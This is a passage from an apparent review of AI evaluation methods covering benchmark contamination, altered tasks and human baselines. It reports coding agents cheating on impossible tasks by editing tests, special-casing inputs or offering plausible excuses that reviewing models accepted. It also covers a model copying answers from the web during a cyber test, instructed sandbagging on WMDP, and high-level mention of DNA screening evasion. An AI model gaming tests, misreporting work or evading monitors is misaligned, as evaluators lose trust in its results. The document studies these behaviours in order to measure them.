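MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, applies the same idea to scores. It takes 89 coding tasks from Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, a set of 113 long software tasks in five programming languages, and changes what they require or the code that the agent starts from. One change requires lowercase filenames. It updates the official solutions and tests to match. Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions of the 89 tasks.

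| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Each model made four attempts at every original task and two at every changed one. If the attempts are independent, each drop is uncertain by about eight points either way. The drops are probably real, but the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

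Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks. They do not treat the falls as proof that the tests leaked, because training a model on many similar tasks can produce the same falls. They also did not test people on either version, so they cannot calculate an excess drop. Programmers might have lost 13 points as well, since even a trivial-sounding extra requirement gives any solver one more thing to get wrong.

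Mistakes in the changed tasks would lower scores too. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aligning Autoresearch* that a low score is weak evidence by itself because a broken task, an impossible requirement or a faulty marking program can all produce one. Running the official solution through the new tests rules out some of these faults, but it does not show that the instructions include everything a solver needs to know.

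The failed programs may be more informative than how far scores fall. If a task now requires lowercase filenames, an agent that relies on the old solution will write a program that is correct except for the filenames. An agent that finds the changed task harder will make a wider range of mistakes. If a large share of the failed programs would have passed the original tests, that would suggest memory or habit. All five models failed in this way on the "median" lookalike that Sendyka and colleagues wrote.

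People can make the same mistake, particularly if they have practised the original task. A useful comparison would give the changed task to programmers who have never seen the original. If these programmers rarely overlooked the new requirement and the models often did, task difficulty would not explain the models' errors.

### Tasks that no one can pass honestly

Evaluators can avoid the problem of difficulty by making a task impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests for coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. Suppose a function should return 4 when its input is 2. The "one-off" version changes a single test to expect 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that expects 5, so no program can pass both tests without cheating.

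The agents could see the tests, but their instructions told them to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore counted every pass as cheating. A pass is by design what Sugawara and colleagues call case C, because the model succeeds at a task that an honest person must fail.

An AI model wrote the altered tests, so the researchers had to check them. For 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses real faults in large software projects, they confirmed that both the official solution and an unchanged program failed the new tests. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. It could still miss a test that requires behaviour the description allows but the official solution lacks. A program that follows the description could pass such a test, so a programmer should check a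 sample.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off versions of 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only three (2.9%). The researchers had no official solutions to check the LiveCodeBench alterations against, so those three passes might have been honest. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

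Some agents edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote programs that detected the test and returned the expected output, or that gave different outputs for the same input depending on how many times they had received it.

The rates depended heavily on the conditions:

- **Instructions:** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. The choice of instructions made no significant difference to scores on the original tasks.
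- **A way out:** When agents could stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- **Repeated attempts:** Letting agents submit several times with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.
- **Access to the tests:** Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks.

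These results measure how often a model cheats when it cannot pass any other way. A model has less reason to cheat on a task it can solve, so the rates don't show how much of its ordinary score comes from cheating. GPT-5's 54%, for example, does not mean that half of its ordinary passes were dishonest. The rates are still a reason to treat visible tests as risky and to check how a model obtained its passes.

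A cyber evaluation could use the same design by repairing the deliberate weakness in a capture-the-flag challenge and leaving the flag in place. An agent that still returned the flag must have reached it some other way, perhaps through a file the evaluator forgot to remove or a second weakness the challenge's author did not know about. Finding a second weakness would be a real success, so someone would have to read the record of the attempt to tell which had happened.

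### Answers on the web and in the test files

A model that has not trained on a test can still find the answers while taking it. In August 2026, a security company reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had done this on a cyber test. Chivers, in the news outlet Semafor, noted that the answers were freely available online and that the model had not tried to hack into anything. According to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (每日经济新闻, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, whose test environment the company had used, blamed a faulty set-up.

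The score from such a run is no evidence that the model can find weaknesses in software. But whether a search counts as leakage depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Real attackers can use the web, so an evaluator who wants to know what they could achieve has good reason to allow it. Attackers would also look up how a known weakness works, but finding a published solution to the test is different because a real target doesn't have one.

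The files an agent receives can also contain the answers. Li, Jin and colleagues had an AI agent create new tests for other agents. In one test, the solver had to judge whether a scientist's reply had dealt with a reviewer's criticism. The files were supposed to contain neutral evidence, but some had notes that gave away the answer, such as a remark that a table did not include the models the reviewer had asked for. Another AI model checking the test noticed the notes and concluded that they explained why the solvers had done so well.

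Some test-makers try to close these routes in advance. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a test that Meta released in May 2026. The agent can run a program but not read its code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. It has no internet access, and Meta removed the original code and its history of changes from the files. The programs are public, so a model may have seen their code in training, but Vetto argues that this does not mean it can rebuild a program from its behaviour. That is plausible for very large programs but less convincing for a short puzzle with a published solution.

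### Reading the record of an attempt

A transcript records what an agent wrote, the commands it ran and the results it got. Unlike a score, it can show that an agent opened an answer file. But one attempt can produce millions of words, so reviewers increasingly use AI models to read transcripts.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built AI scanners for four problems: access to the answer, broken tools, tasks an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about answer format. They checked the scanners against human reviewers on 742 transcripts, some from CVE-Bench, a cyber test. The scanners found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that people reviewing a random sample would probably have missed. The scanners missed other problems, and their accuracy varied a lot between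 benchmarks.

The human reviewers could see what the scanners had flagged before giving their own judgment. This helps reviewers find problems in long transcripts, but it makes their judgments less independent of the scanners' results. Reviewers may have missed the same problems as the scanners, which would make the scanners look more reliable than they are.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts a reviewer has to read before a clean result means much. Let *v* be the share of transcripts with a problem, *s* the chance that the reviewer notices a problem when there is one, and *n* the number of transcripts. The chance of finding nothing is:

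(1 − *v* × *s*)ⁿ

If 5% of transcripts have a problem and a human reviewer notices 80% of them, the chance that the reviewer finds none in 75 transcripts is 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5%. With a scanner that detects only half, it takes about 120 transcripts to get the chance that low. The calculation assumes that the transcripts are independent. Ten attempts at the same task share the same files and faults, so they provide less evidence than attempts at ten different tasks.

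A reviewer may realistically notice only half of the problems. Zhong and colleagues had AI models review transcripts in which an agent had passed an impossible task, which it could only do by cheating. The reviewing models caught 86% to 89% of the cases on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the tasks from large software projects. A reviewer who catches 42% of cases would need about 142 clean transcripts.

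In some of the missed cases, the agent gave a plausible excuse. One task was to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names, but the altered test required the program to prefer them. Claude Opus 4.1 did what the test required and justified it as "backward compatibility", meaning that older software would still work. The reviewing model accepted this justification, although the change contradicted the task.

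Transcripts reveal copied files more reliably than remembered answers. A model that knows the solution can write it down, and its transcript will look like a very good solver's. Unusually, Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned the hidden rules in its reasoning.

Reading transcripts can also show that a score is too low. Mohl and colleagues mention an earlier UK AI Security Institute review of 6,390 transcripts, in which one model had submitted a refusal as its answer to about 30% of its tasks. The marking program would have recorded these refusals as failures, which in a dangerous capability evaluation could make a model look less capable than it is.

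### Altering public hacking challenges

Capture-the-flag challenges are especially prone to leakage because contestants often publish their solutions after a competition. Honarvar and colleagues disguised challenges from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode, but kept the original solutions. To test for recall, an evaluator has to change the challenge so that the published solution no longer works.

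The simplest change is to replace the flag with a new one. A model that submits the old flag has remembered or looked up the answer. But this detects only recall of the flag itself, because a model that remembers the method can use it to get the new flag.

Changing the method takes more care. In Dynastic, a simple code-breaking challenge in Cybench, the solver gets a scrambled message and the short program that scrambled it. The program moves each letter along the alphabet by a number of places equal to its position in the message. An evaluator could change the program to move each letter by twice its position. A solver who reads the program could undo the new rule about as easily as the old one, but repeating the published solution would produce nonsense.

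If a model solved the original but produced that particular nonsense on the changed version, its score on the original would probably reflect recall. If it solved both, it would have shown that it can work out this kind of puzzle, even if it had seen the published solution.

Published results from cyber challenges altered in this way are hard to find. Larger challenges are also more difficult to change than Dynastic, because a new weakness may be easier or harder to find than the old one. An evaluator could start with a few short puzzles, where experienced contestants can check that the difficulty has stayed about the same.

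## Other reasons a model may succeed where people fail

Sometimes a model solves an altered task that no person could, which is case C in the scheme of Sugawara and colleagues. The model may have seen the answer, but it may also know more than the people tested, work out what the missing question was, or read damaged text better than people can. The last three are real abilities, and some could help an attacker, so an evaluator who attributes every such result to leakage may dismiss good evidence of danger.

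### Knowing more than the people tested

Sugawara and colleagues suggest using fictional passages to stop a model from relying on "prior, true knowledge". This works for reading tests, which measure how well a model uses the passage, but is less suited to most biology tests. A question about an invented virus can test whether a model reasons from a description, but not what it knows about real viruses.

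An evaluator can instead look for something that knowledge of the subject would not provide, such as the letter of the right option. *Artifacts or Abduction* gave four models questions with the right answer printed next to all four letters, and asked which letter was correct. Other versions left the options blank or removed them. An expert could only guess the letter, but a model that had memorised the answer key might give the right one. Only one result beat the strategy of always giving the most common letter, and only barely. The test would miss a model that had memorised the words of the right answer but not its letter.

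Wrong options can also help detect leakage, because knowing the subject does not reveal which mistakes the question-writer chose to include. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guess answer options, and counted only exact matches. The models guessed right much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some options in the new problems, and the researchers suspect that patterns helped, since the option after 10, 20 and 30, for example, is probably 40. A correct guess is therefore weak evidence of leakage unless the evaluator knows how often models guess right on new questions of the same type.

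*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a way to distinguish memory from inference in programming tasks. Human experts split each task's description into pieces and revealed them to the model one at a time, from broad to specific. At first the model saw only the task's ID and a few pieces, with no access to the code, the tests or the official solution. After each round, the experts checked whether the model had stated details they had not yet revealed.

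A good programmer might guess the likely cause of a fault from a vague description, but not the exact name of an obscure setting. The experts had to judge which details someone could have guessed. They could check those judgments by giving the same pieces to programmers who had never seen the task.

An agent's finished work can also provide evidence about whether it had seen the solution before. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper on a set of coding tasks, compares agents' programs with the official solutions. Even the programs that passed differed too much from the official code to be word-for-word copies. The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination, since an agent could remember the method and write new code.

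The most general check is to write new questions about the same facts. Suppose a test asks which enzyme retroviruses use to copy RNA into DNA. A new question could ask which step of infection a drug would stop by blocking that enzyme. A model that knows how retroviruses work should be able to answer both, while one that has memorised only the first answer may not.

People may disagree about how different the new question needs to be. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about whether language models have minds, calls newly made tasks the gold standard for ruling out contamination. It adds that a minor variation on a task in the training data might itself count as contamination. But the more a new question differs from the old one, the more likely it is to require different knowledge, which makes a lower score harder to interpret.

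### Working out the missing question

A multiple-choice item can sometimes still be solved after the question is removed. Suppose the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. One solver might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink. Another might realise that the question is probably about recycling and pick the can for that reason, which requires some of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

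In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three public multiple-choice tests, covering school science (ARC), college subjects (MMLU) and graduate subjects (SuperGPQA). The models saw either the question and its answer options or the options alone, and answered with and without reasoning first. All of them scored well above chance from the options alone, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved the options-only score in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, compared with at least 25 when the models could see the question.

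The researchers then read 180 of the explanations that three models gave for their options-only answers on ARC. Some were superficial. In one, the model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, looked for what the options had in common or guessed the missing question. The table shows how often a guessed question had the same meaning as the real one.

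| Test | When the model chose the right answer | When it chose a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 83% | 9% |
| MMLU | 77% | 13% |

This suggests that the models often succeeded by inferring the question, but a model that picked an option on a hunch and then invented a question to fit it would also match the real question more often when the hunch was right. Written explanations are also an unreliable guide to how a model reached its answer, though these passed some checks. When the researchers changed the options in 42 questions, for example by duplicating the right answer or inserting "banana", the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

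Replacing the right option with another correct one tests more directly whether a model has inferred the missing question. One ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle. If it had inferred the question, it should have picked the stove.

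In the earlier experiments in *Artifacts or Abduction*, models first wrote a question based on the options, then answered it in a separate step. The researchers examined 50 cases in which Llama 2 chose the right option. In 43 of them, at least one option answered the invented question, and 18 of those 43 questions (42%) had the same meaning as the original. In 50 cases where the model chose a wrong option, none of the invented questions did. No invented question matched the original word for word, which makes exact memorisation unlikely, but the model could still have memorised the gist of the question.

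In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues did not count a question as having a shortcut if the models had inferred the question. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this rule reduced the share of questions counted as having shortcuts from 83% to 6%.

The rule separates shortcuts from inference but doesn't detect leakage. The same audit found 47% of the TruthfulQA questions online. A model trained on them may recognise the options and recall the matching question, which the rule would count as a successful inference. New questions with equally revealing options would help here too. If models inferred these questions just as often, memory would be an unlikely explanation.

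O'Brien and colleagues did not check how the models had answered the questions left out of WMDP-Bio Robust, so the models may have answered some of them by knowing biology.

### Repairing damaged text

Cao and colleagues found that GPT-4 could unscramble the words in sentences from news published between March and August 2023, which it was unlikely to have seen in training. This is good evidence that models can repair text without having memorised it. The researchers describe the task as often hard even for people, but they did not test people on it.

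The ability to read scrambled text varied a lot between models. When every word in a set of mathematics word problems was scrambled, GPT-4's score fell from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. A new model may therefore start solving garbled tasks that its predecessor failed only because it is better at repairing text.

But a solver can only restore what can be inferred from the remaining text. "oJn amRh" still contains every letter of "Jon Rahm". If the name were missing altogether, someone who follows golf could supply it from the statement that the player won the 2023 Masters. *Word Form Matters* similarly notes that after "The nurse gave the patient a", readers already expect a word like "medicine". Context would not help with an arbitrary detail, such as the number of samples in an invented experiment. If a model correctly restores missing details like this on many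 tasks, it has probably seen the originals.

The other control is to garble new tasks in the same way, as Sendyka and colleagues did. Song and colleagues had no such control for their finding that several damaged copies of a question sometimes worked better than one full copy. They expected the effect to grow with the number of copies if memory was the cause. But if each copy omits something different, more copies will restore more of the question, so ordinary repair could produce the same trend. They allow for this in their mathematical argument but assume the benefit is small, because the full copy should already contain nearly everything. Running the experiment on 100 newly written questions would test that assumption, because leaked answers could not explain a rise in scores there.

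### When a lower score does not mean less skill

A fall in score on an altered version can be just as misleading. For example, turning a multiple-choice question into an open one may make a model refuse to answer, and a marking program will usually count the refusal as a wrong answer.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) measured this on 3,668 WMDP questions in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They removed the answer options and reworded questions that depended on them, so that "Which of the following genes" became "What genes". Two small open models then answered each question several times.

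| Model | Open answers collected | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36,680 | 3,713 | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29,344 | 375 | 1.3% |

When the same questions came with answer options, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form. Their accuracy was also about the same on the questions they tended to refuse as on the others. The refusals therefore did not indicate that the models lacked the knowledge.

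The main cause seems to be the instruction to reply with only a letter. The researchers tested this on questions that Llama usually refused in open form, leaving the options in place. They measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", as in "I cannot", because 99.5% of its refusals started that way and only 1.7% of its other answers did. Adding the instruction reduced this probability from about 50% to about 5%. When they disabled ten parts of Llama that push it towards an answer letter, the probability rose from under 1% to about 5%. Doing the same in Qwen did not bring refusals back.

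A model that knows the answers to 60% of a test's questions but refuses one question in ten at random would score 54% rather than 60% on the open version. The drop could be much larger for a commercial model with strict safeguards, such as the Anthropic model whose refusals SecureBio tracked.

Evaluators should therefore report refusals separately from wrong answers. They can also calculate accuracy on the answered questions alone, but this will mislead if the model mainly refuses the hardest ones. A high multiple-choice score on WMDP shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that it would share it when a user asks an open question.

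A model may also do worse than it could because it recognises a test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B differed between test questions and ordinary requests. In a separate experiment, they told the model to do badly on 1,000 WMDP questions, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model must have known many of the right answers to avoid them, but a smaller fall would have looked like a lack of knowledge.

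The experiment shows that a model can know more than its score indicates, but it does not show that models underperform by their own choice, since this one was following an instruction. Altered questions may make the problem worse, because garbled text or a missing image could make it more obvious to the model that it is taking a test. If a model's score falls on an altered version, the evaluator should check whether it also falls on harmless questions altered in the same way. A fall only on the dangerous subject would suggest that the model was refusing or holding back, provided the two sets were equally difficult.

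### When recall is the danger

In a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that remembers facts someone could use is as concerning as one that works them out, because a correct and useful instruction helps a novice either way. This doesn't apply if the model remembers only the answer key.

| What the model remembers | Likely result on a new question about the same fact | What its score fails to show |
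|---|---|---|
| The letter of the right option | It guesses | That it knows the fact |
| The right answer to one question | It may fail if the question approaches the fact differently | That it knows the subject more widely |
| The underlying facts | It answers correctly | That it can solve unfamiliar problems |

Knowing that the answer to a WMDP question is B would not help anyone make a weapon. Even remembering every question in full would help little, because the writers left out truly dangerous information. The worry is that the model also learned from the scientific literature behind the questions. The answers to troubleshooting questions are practical advice, so a model that has memorised a leaked one could pass that advice on, but only to someone with the same problem.

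If the model has learned the facts, its score is evidence that it can supply information, but not that it can diagnose a failure nobody has written about or that a novice could carry out its advice.

A model can also provide dangerous information it has not memorised, by reading it in a document. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Models whose training data had been filtered to remove dangerous biology did well when they could read the relevant abstract. A low score on a memory test would therefore understate what these models could do with documents supplied by an attacker.

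O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that depends on a search tool probably gives its user limited extra help, since the user could search directly. The same reasoning applies to facts the model remembers that are easy to look up. The model's recall is likely to matter more when the facts are scattered across many papers or when a novice wouldn't know what to search for.

### What a contaminated score is worth

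Some developers already set contaminated results aside. According to *SWE Atlas*, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, because of contamination. Anthropic looked for signs of memorisation in three versions of SWE-bench and left the suspect problems out of its headline figures for Claude Opus 4.7. Leaving such problems out is fairer than marking them wrong, which is how the Anti-Hack score treats them.

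No standard correction would make a contaminated score sound. In the *BenchMarker* audit, Balepur and colleagues compared accuracy on questions that appeared online with accuracy on the rest. On MMLU, models scored 85% on the online questions and 75% on the others. But the average difference across all 12 tests was only about two points, and on eight of the tests the models did slightly worse on the online questions. A question that appears online may not have been in the training data, and the online questions may have been harder or easier to begin with.

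A model that scores low on a leaked test despite having seen the answers probably lacks the skill, unless it was refusing or underperforming. A high score is much less informative, because a model without the skill could have got it by recalling the answers.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous rises to:

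0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

The evaluator then learns that the answers had leaked so thoroughly that a harmless model would also have passed 90% of the time. The same calculation now gives 50%, the evaluator's starting estimate. If the leak was partial and a harmless model would have passed 60% of the time, the result is 60%. In both cases, the model is at least as likely to be dangerous as it seemed before the test.

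## Choosing the human solvers and the conditions they work under

Evaluators need different people for each of three purposes: showing that a task is possible, judging whether an altered version still contains the answer, and supplying a baseline score.

| Use | Suitable people | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the task is possible | The strongest solvers available, with plenty of time | One success is enough |
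| Judge whether an altered version still contains the answer | People with the skill who have not seen the original | At least three per question, working separately |
| Supply a baseline score | A typical sample of the group that the claim is about | Often dozens, depending on the precision needed |

If one person solves a task without cheating, the task is possible, but a few failures are only weak evidence that it is impossible. If each expert has a 30% chance of solving a task, a group of three will all fail 34% of the time. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as its baseline. This sets a high bar for the models, but the best attempt tends to improve as more people try, so it does not describe a typical expert.

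People who judge whether a task is solvable can easily miss faults. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three software experts separately reviewed each of 1,699 coding problems, and 500 problems passed. At least six engineers later re-examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. They found that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for anyone. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a fault, three independent reviewers will all miss it 12.5% of the time, and six will all miss it 1.6% of the time.

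Reviewers also need to check the original question. In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a question only if an AI model could answer it with the right documents and strong models could not answer it without any. People then audited a sample. A human solvability check should likewise test both the original question and the stripped version, because if people cannot solve the original, their failure on the stripped version does not show what the change removed.

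The people who check the questions should not also supply the baseline, since they may have seen the answers. In *GAIN* (2026), a test of when models break a rule to achieve a goal, three annotators checked the 1,200 scenarios, and seven other people then responded to each one. The researchers added dummy scenarios that told people which option to choose, to exclude anyone who wasn't paying attention.

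### Novices, specialists and general biologists

The right group for a human baseline depends on the claim it is meant to support. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This suits a claim about human abilities in general, but most of these people would have to guess on a virology test. Comparing two versions of a question requires people who do reasonably well on the original, and many participants in Khouja and colleagues' trial of respelled language puzzles did not.

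The Virology Capabilities Test matched its questions to each expert's field, so the experts' 22.1% reflects specialists answering within their own fields, not one person taking the whole test. An influenza specialist would probably do worse on questions about herpesviruses, so a model that scores 22.1% across all fields may already know more than most individual virologists. General biologists would probably score lower still, so using them as the baseline would make the same model's lead look larger.

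Matching has a drawback when the evaluator removes a detail from a question, because a specialist may fill it in from experience, as a Pali scholar might in the puzzles that Majmudar and Filatova altered. Adding a group of general biologists would help detect this. If they can solve the original question but not the altered one, while specialists can solve both, the specialists are probably supplying the detail themselves.

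The specialists' low average is also a problem, because it leaves little room for their score to fall. An evaluator could keep only the questions that specialists usually get right, but should use one group to choose the questions and another to test the altered versions. Some of the first group's correct answers will have been lucky, so their scores on the chosen questions would probably fall on a second attempt even if the questions hadn't changed.

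Solvers' prior exposure to a task also matters. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, times people on software tasks to estimate their difficulty. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that these people were experts in the field but new to the particular code, and that someone who already knew it might be faster. For an altered task, the evaluator should ask people afterwards whether they recognised it and report the results of those who did separately.

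### Time, pay and tools

A person may know the science and still fail a test because they ran out of time or could not use the software. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance (what a solver does on the test) and competence (the underlying ability). A model that refuses a question it could have answered also has more competence than its performance suggests.

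This distinction helps with a disagreement about tools. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, suggest letting people use the tools they normally work with, even if these differ from the model's. Identical tools make the performances comparable, but a biologist who normally uses design software may do badly when forced to write code. Familiar tools are fairer for a claim about competence. To measure how much an alteration lowers people's scores, keeping conditions the same for both versions matters most.

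Web access can undermine an altered question, because a solver might search for a phrase from it and find the original. Evaluators can prevent this by using unpublished questions or blocking web searches.

Time limits can unintentionally change a baseline. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates the human time for a task from successful attempts only, so it leaves out someone who gives up after ten hours, even though their failure suggests that the task takes longer than the successful attempts indicate. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the models' estimated horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

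Pay affects whether people persist. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* reports that METR gives little weight to its human success rates because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. A bonus for correct answers gives people more reason to keep trying than a flat fee does. Preparation may also help. *TasteVal* paid its experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they saw the task. People, unlike models, get tired, as *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, so a long test should be split into sessions.

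Readers can only judge these choices if evaluators report them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. They ask developers to describe who the human solvers were, how they were recruited and motivated, what they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. They ask developers with no human baseline to explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues also cite Wei and colleagues (2025) on the problem that some reports describe a model as "above human average" without defining the level of expertise.

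Reporting is often poor outside biology too. Kang and colleagues checked the reports for 101 tests of models that read images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

### Why nobody should attempt both versions

Someone who has seen the original question knows the detail that the stripped version leaves out, and may answer from memory. Reversing the order only partly helps, because the person then has extra time to think about the problem before seeing the original. Having half the group start with each version does not cancel these effects, since remembering the missing detail probably helps much more than the extra thinking time. This problem does not arise with models if the evaluator starts each attempt in a new session with no record of earlier ones.

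Random assignment lets an evaluator compare people's answers to original and altered questions without showing anyone both versions of the same question. Suppose an evaluator has 40 questions and 30 virologists. A random half of the virologists get the originals of questions 1 to 20 and the altered versions of questions 21 to 40, and the other half get the reverse. Each version of each question then receives 15 answers.

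Even if chance puts more of the best virologists in one half, everyone answers 20 originals and 20 altered versions, so a strong half raises the scores on both versions. If the questions cover several specialities, the evaluator should randomise within each one. Otherwise, all the influenza experts might get the same version of the influenza questions.

### What ABC-Bench found

ABC-Bench shows how much a baseline can depend on these choices. Liu and colleagues tested eight AI models and a group of biologists on three practical tasks, which SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* summarises:

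- **Fragment design:** divide a long DNA sequence into pieces that a supplier can make and that will join up correctly.
- **Screening evasion:** redesign the pieces so that suppliers' safety checks do not recognise them, while keeping it possible to assemble the original sequence.
- **Liquid-handling robot:** write a program that makes a laboratory robot carry out the assembly.

The biologists had a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of experience in molecular biology or cloning, and at least two years in Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. They could use the internet but not AI. The researchers checked for AI use with screenshots and by comparing the submissions with answers written by AI models.

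Each model attempted each task ten times, with access to programming tools and, for two tasks, web search. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. The table gives average scores, excluding refused attempts.

| Solver | Fragment design | Screening evasion | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.20 (9 people) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | refused about 90% | 0.93 |
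| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | refused all | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused all | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

\* The model refused at least half of the attempts.

Liu and colleagues conclude that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks, but on screening evasion, only four models answered often enough to support that conclusion.

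The median expert was also a low bar, scoring roughly zero on both fragment design and screening evasion. Liu and colleagues report where each model ranked among the experts, which is enough to estimate individual experts' scores. On fragment design, one expert got a perfect score and four got about 0.75, so the other seven must have scored close to zero for the average to be 0.33. The same reasoning puts seven of the 13 experts near zero on screening evasion.

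The experts' poor programming may explain some of these results. The researchers corrected simple syntax errors before marking, but they still found mistakes in the programs' logic and biology. They acknowledge that an expert would normally design fragments by hand or with dedicated software, so the scores may understate the experts' competence in biology. SecureBio suggests that screening evasion may be the most relevant comparison for biosecurity, because it depends more on biological creativity. The experts also came closest to the models on that task, where Claude Sonnet 4 did better than only seven of the 13.

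The experts spent 175 hours on what appear to have been 36 submissions, including two incomplete ones that the researchers excluded. That is almost five hours per submission, so some people may also have run out of time. Liu and colleagues think early feedback would have led people to spend more time checking their work.

The experts also received an earlier version of the instructions than the models did, with more hints about the method, which should have helped the experts. On the robot task, the models' instructions told them to test their program in a simulator before submitting it, but the experts' instructions did not mention a simulator.

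ABC-Bench is good evidence that these models can do the two well-documented tasks better than many qualified biologists who have to write code, but weaker evidence that the models understand the biology better. The Virology Capabilities Test avoids this problem because its questions require no programming. But its task of choosing the right explanation for a failed experiment is further from practical work than designing something a laboratory could use.

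### How many questions a comparison needs

Small comparisons can still detect large gaps. When Sugawara and colleagues shuffled all the words in 20 exam passages, annotators judged six questions solvable and the model answered 15. Suppose people had taken the test and solved those six. A standard method for small samples (the Wilson interval) gives these 95% ranges:

- people: 30%, with a range of 15% to 52%
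- model: 75%, with a range of 53% to 89%

These ranges are calculated as if the two scores came from separate sets of questions. Both solvers faced the same 20, so the evaluator can pair the results question by question. The comparison then depends on how often only one of them succeeded. The totals of six and 15 allow several patterns, and the table shows the two extremes.

| | Model solved everything people solved | Model missed five that people solved |
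|---|---|---|
| Both solved | 6 | 1 |
| Only the model solved | 9 | 14 |
| Only people solved | 0 | 5 |
| Neither solved | 5 | 0 |
| 95% interval for the 45-point gap | 23 to 67 points | 7 to 83 points |

Let *b* be the number of questions that only the model solved, *c* the number that only people solved, and *n* the total. The intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, where:

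standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

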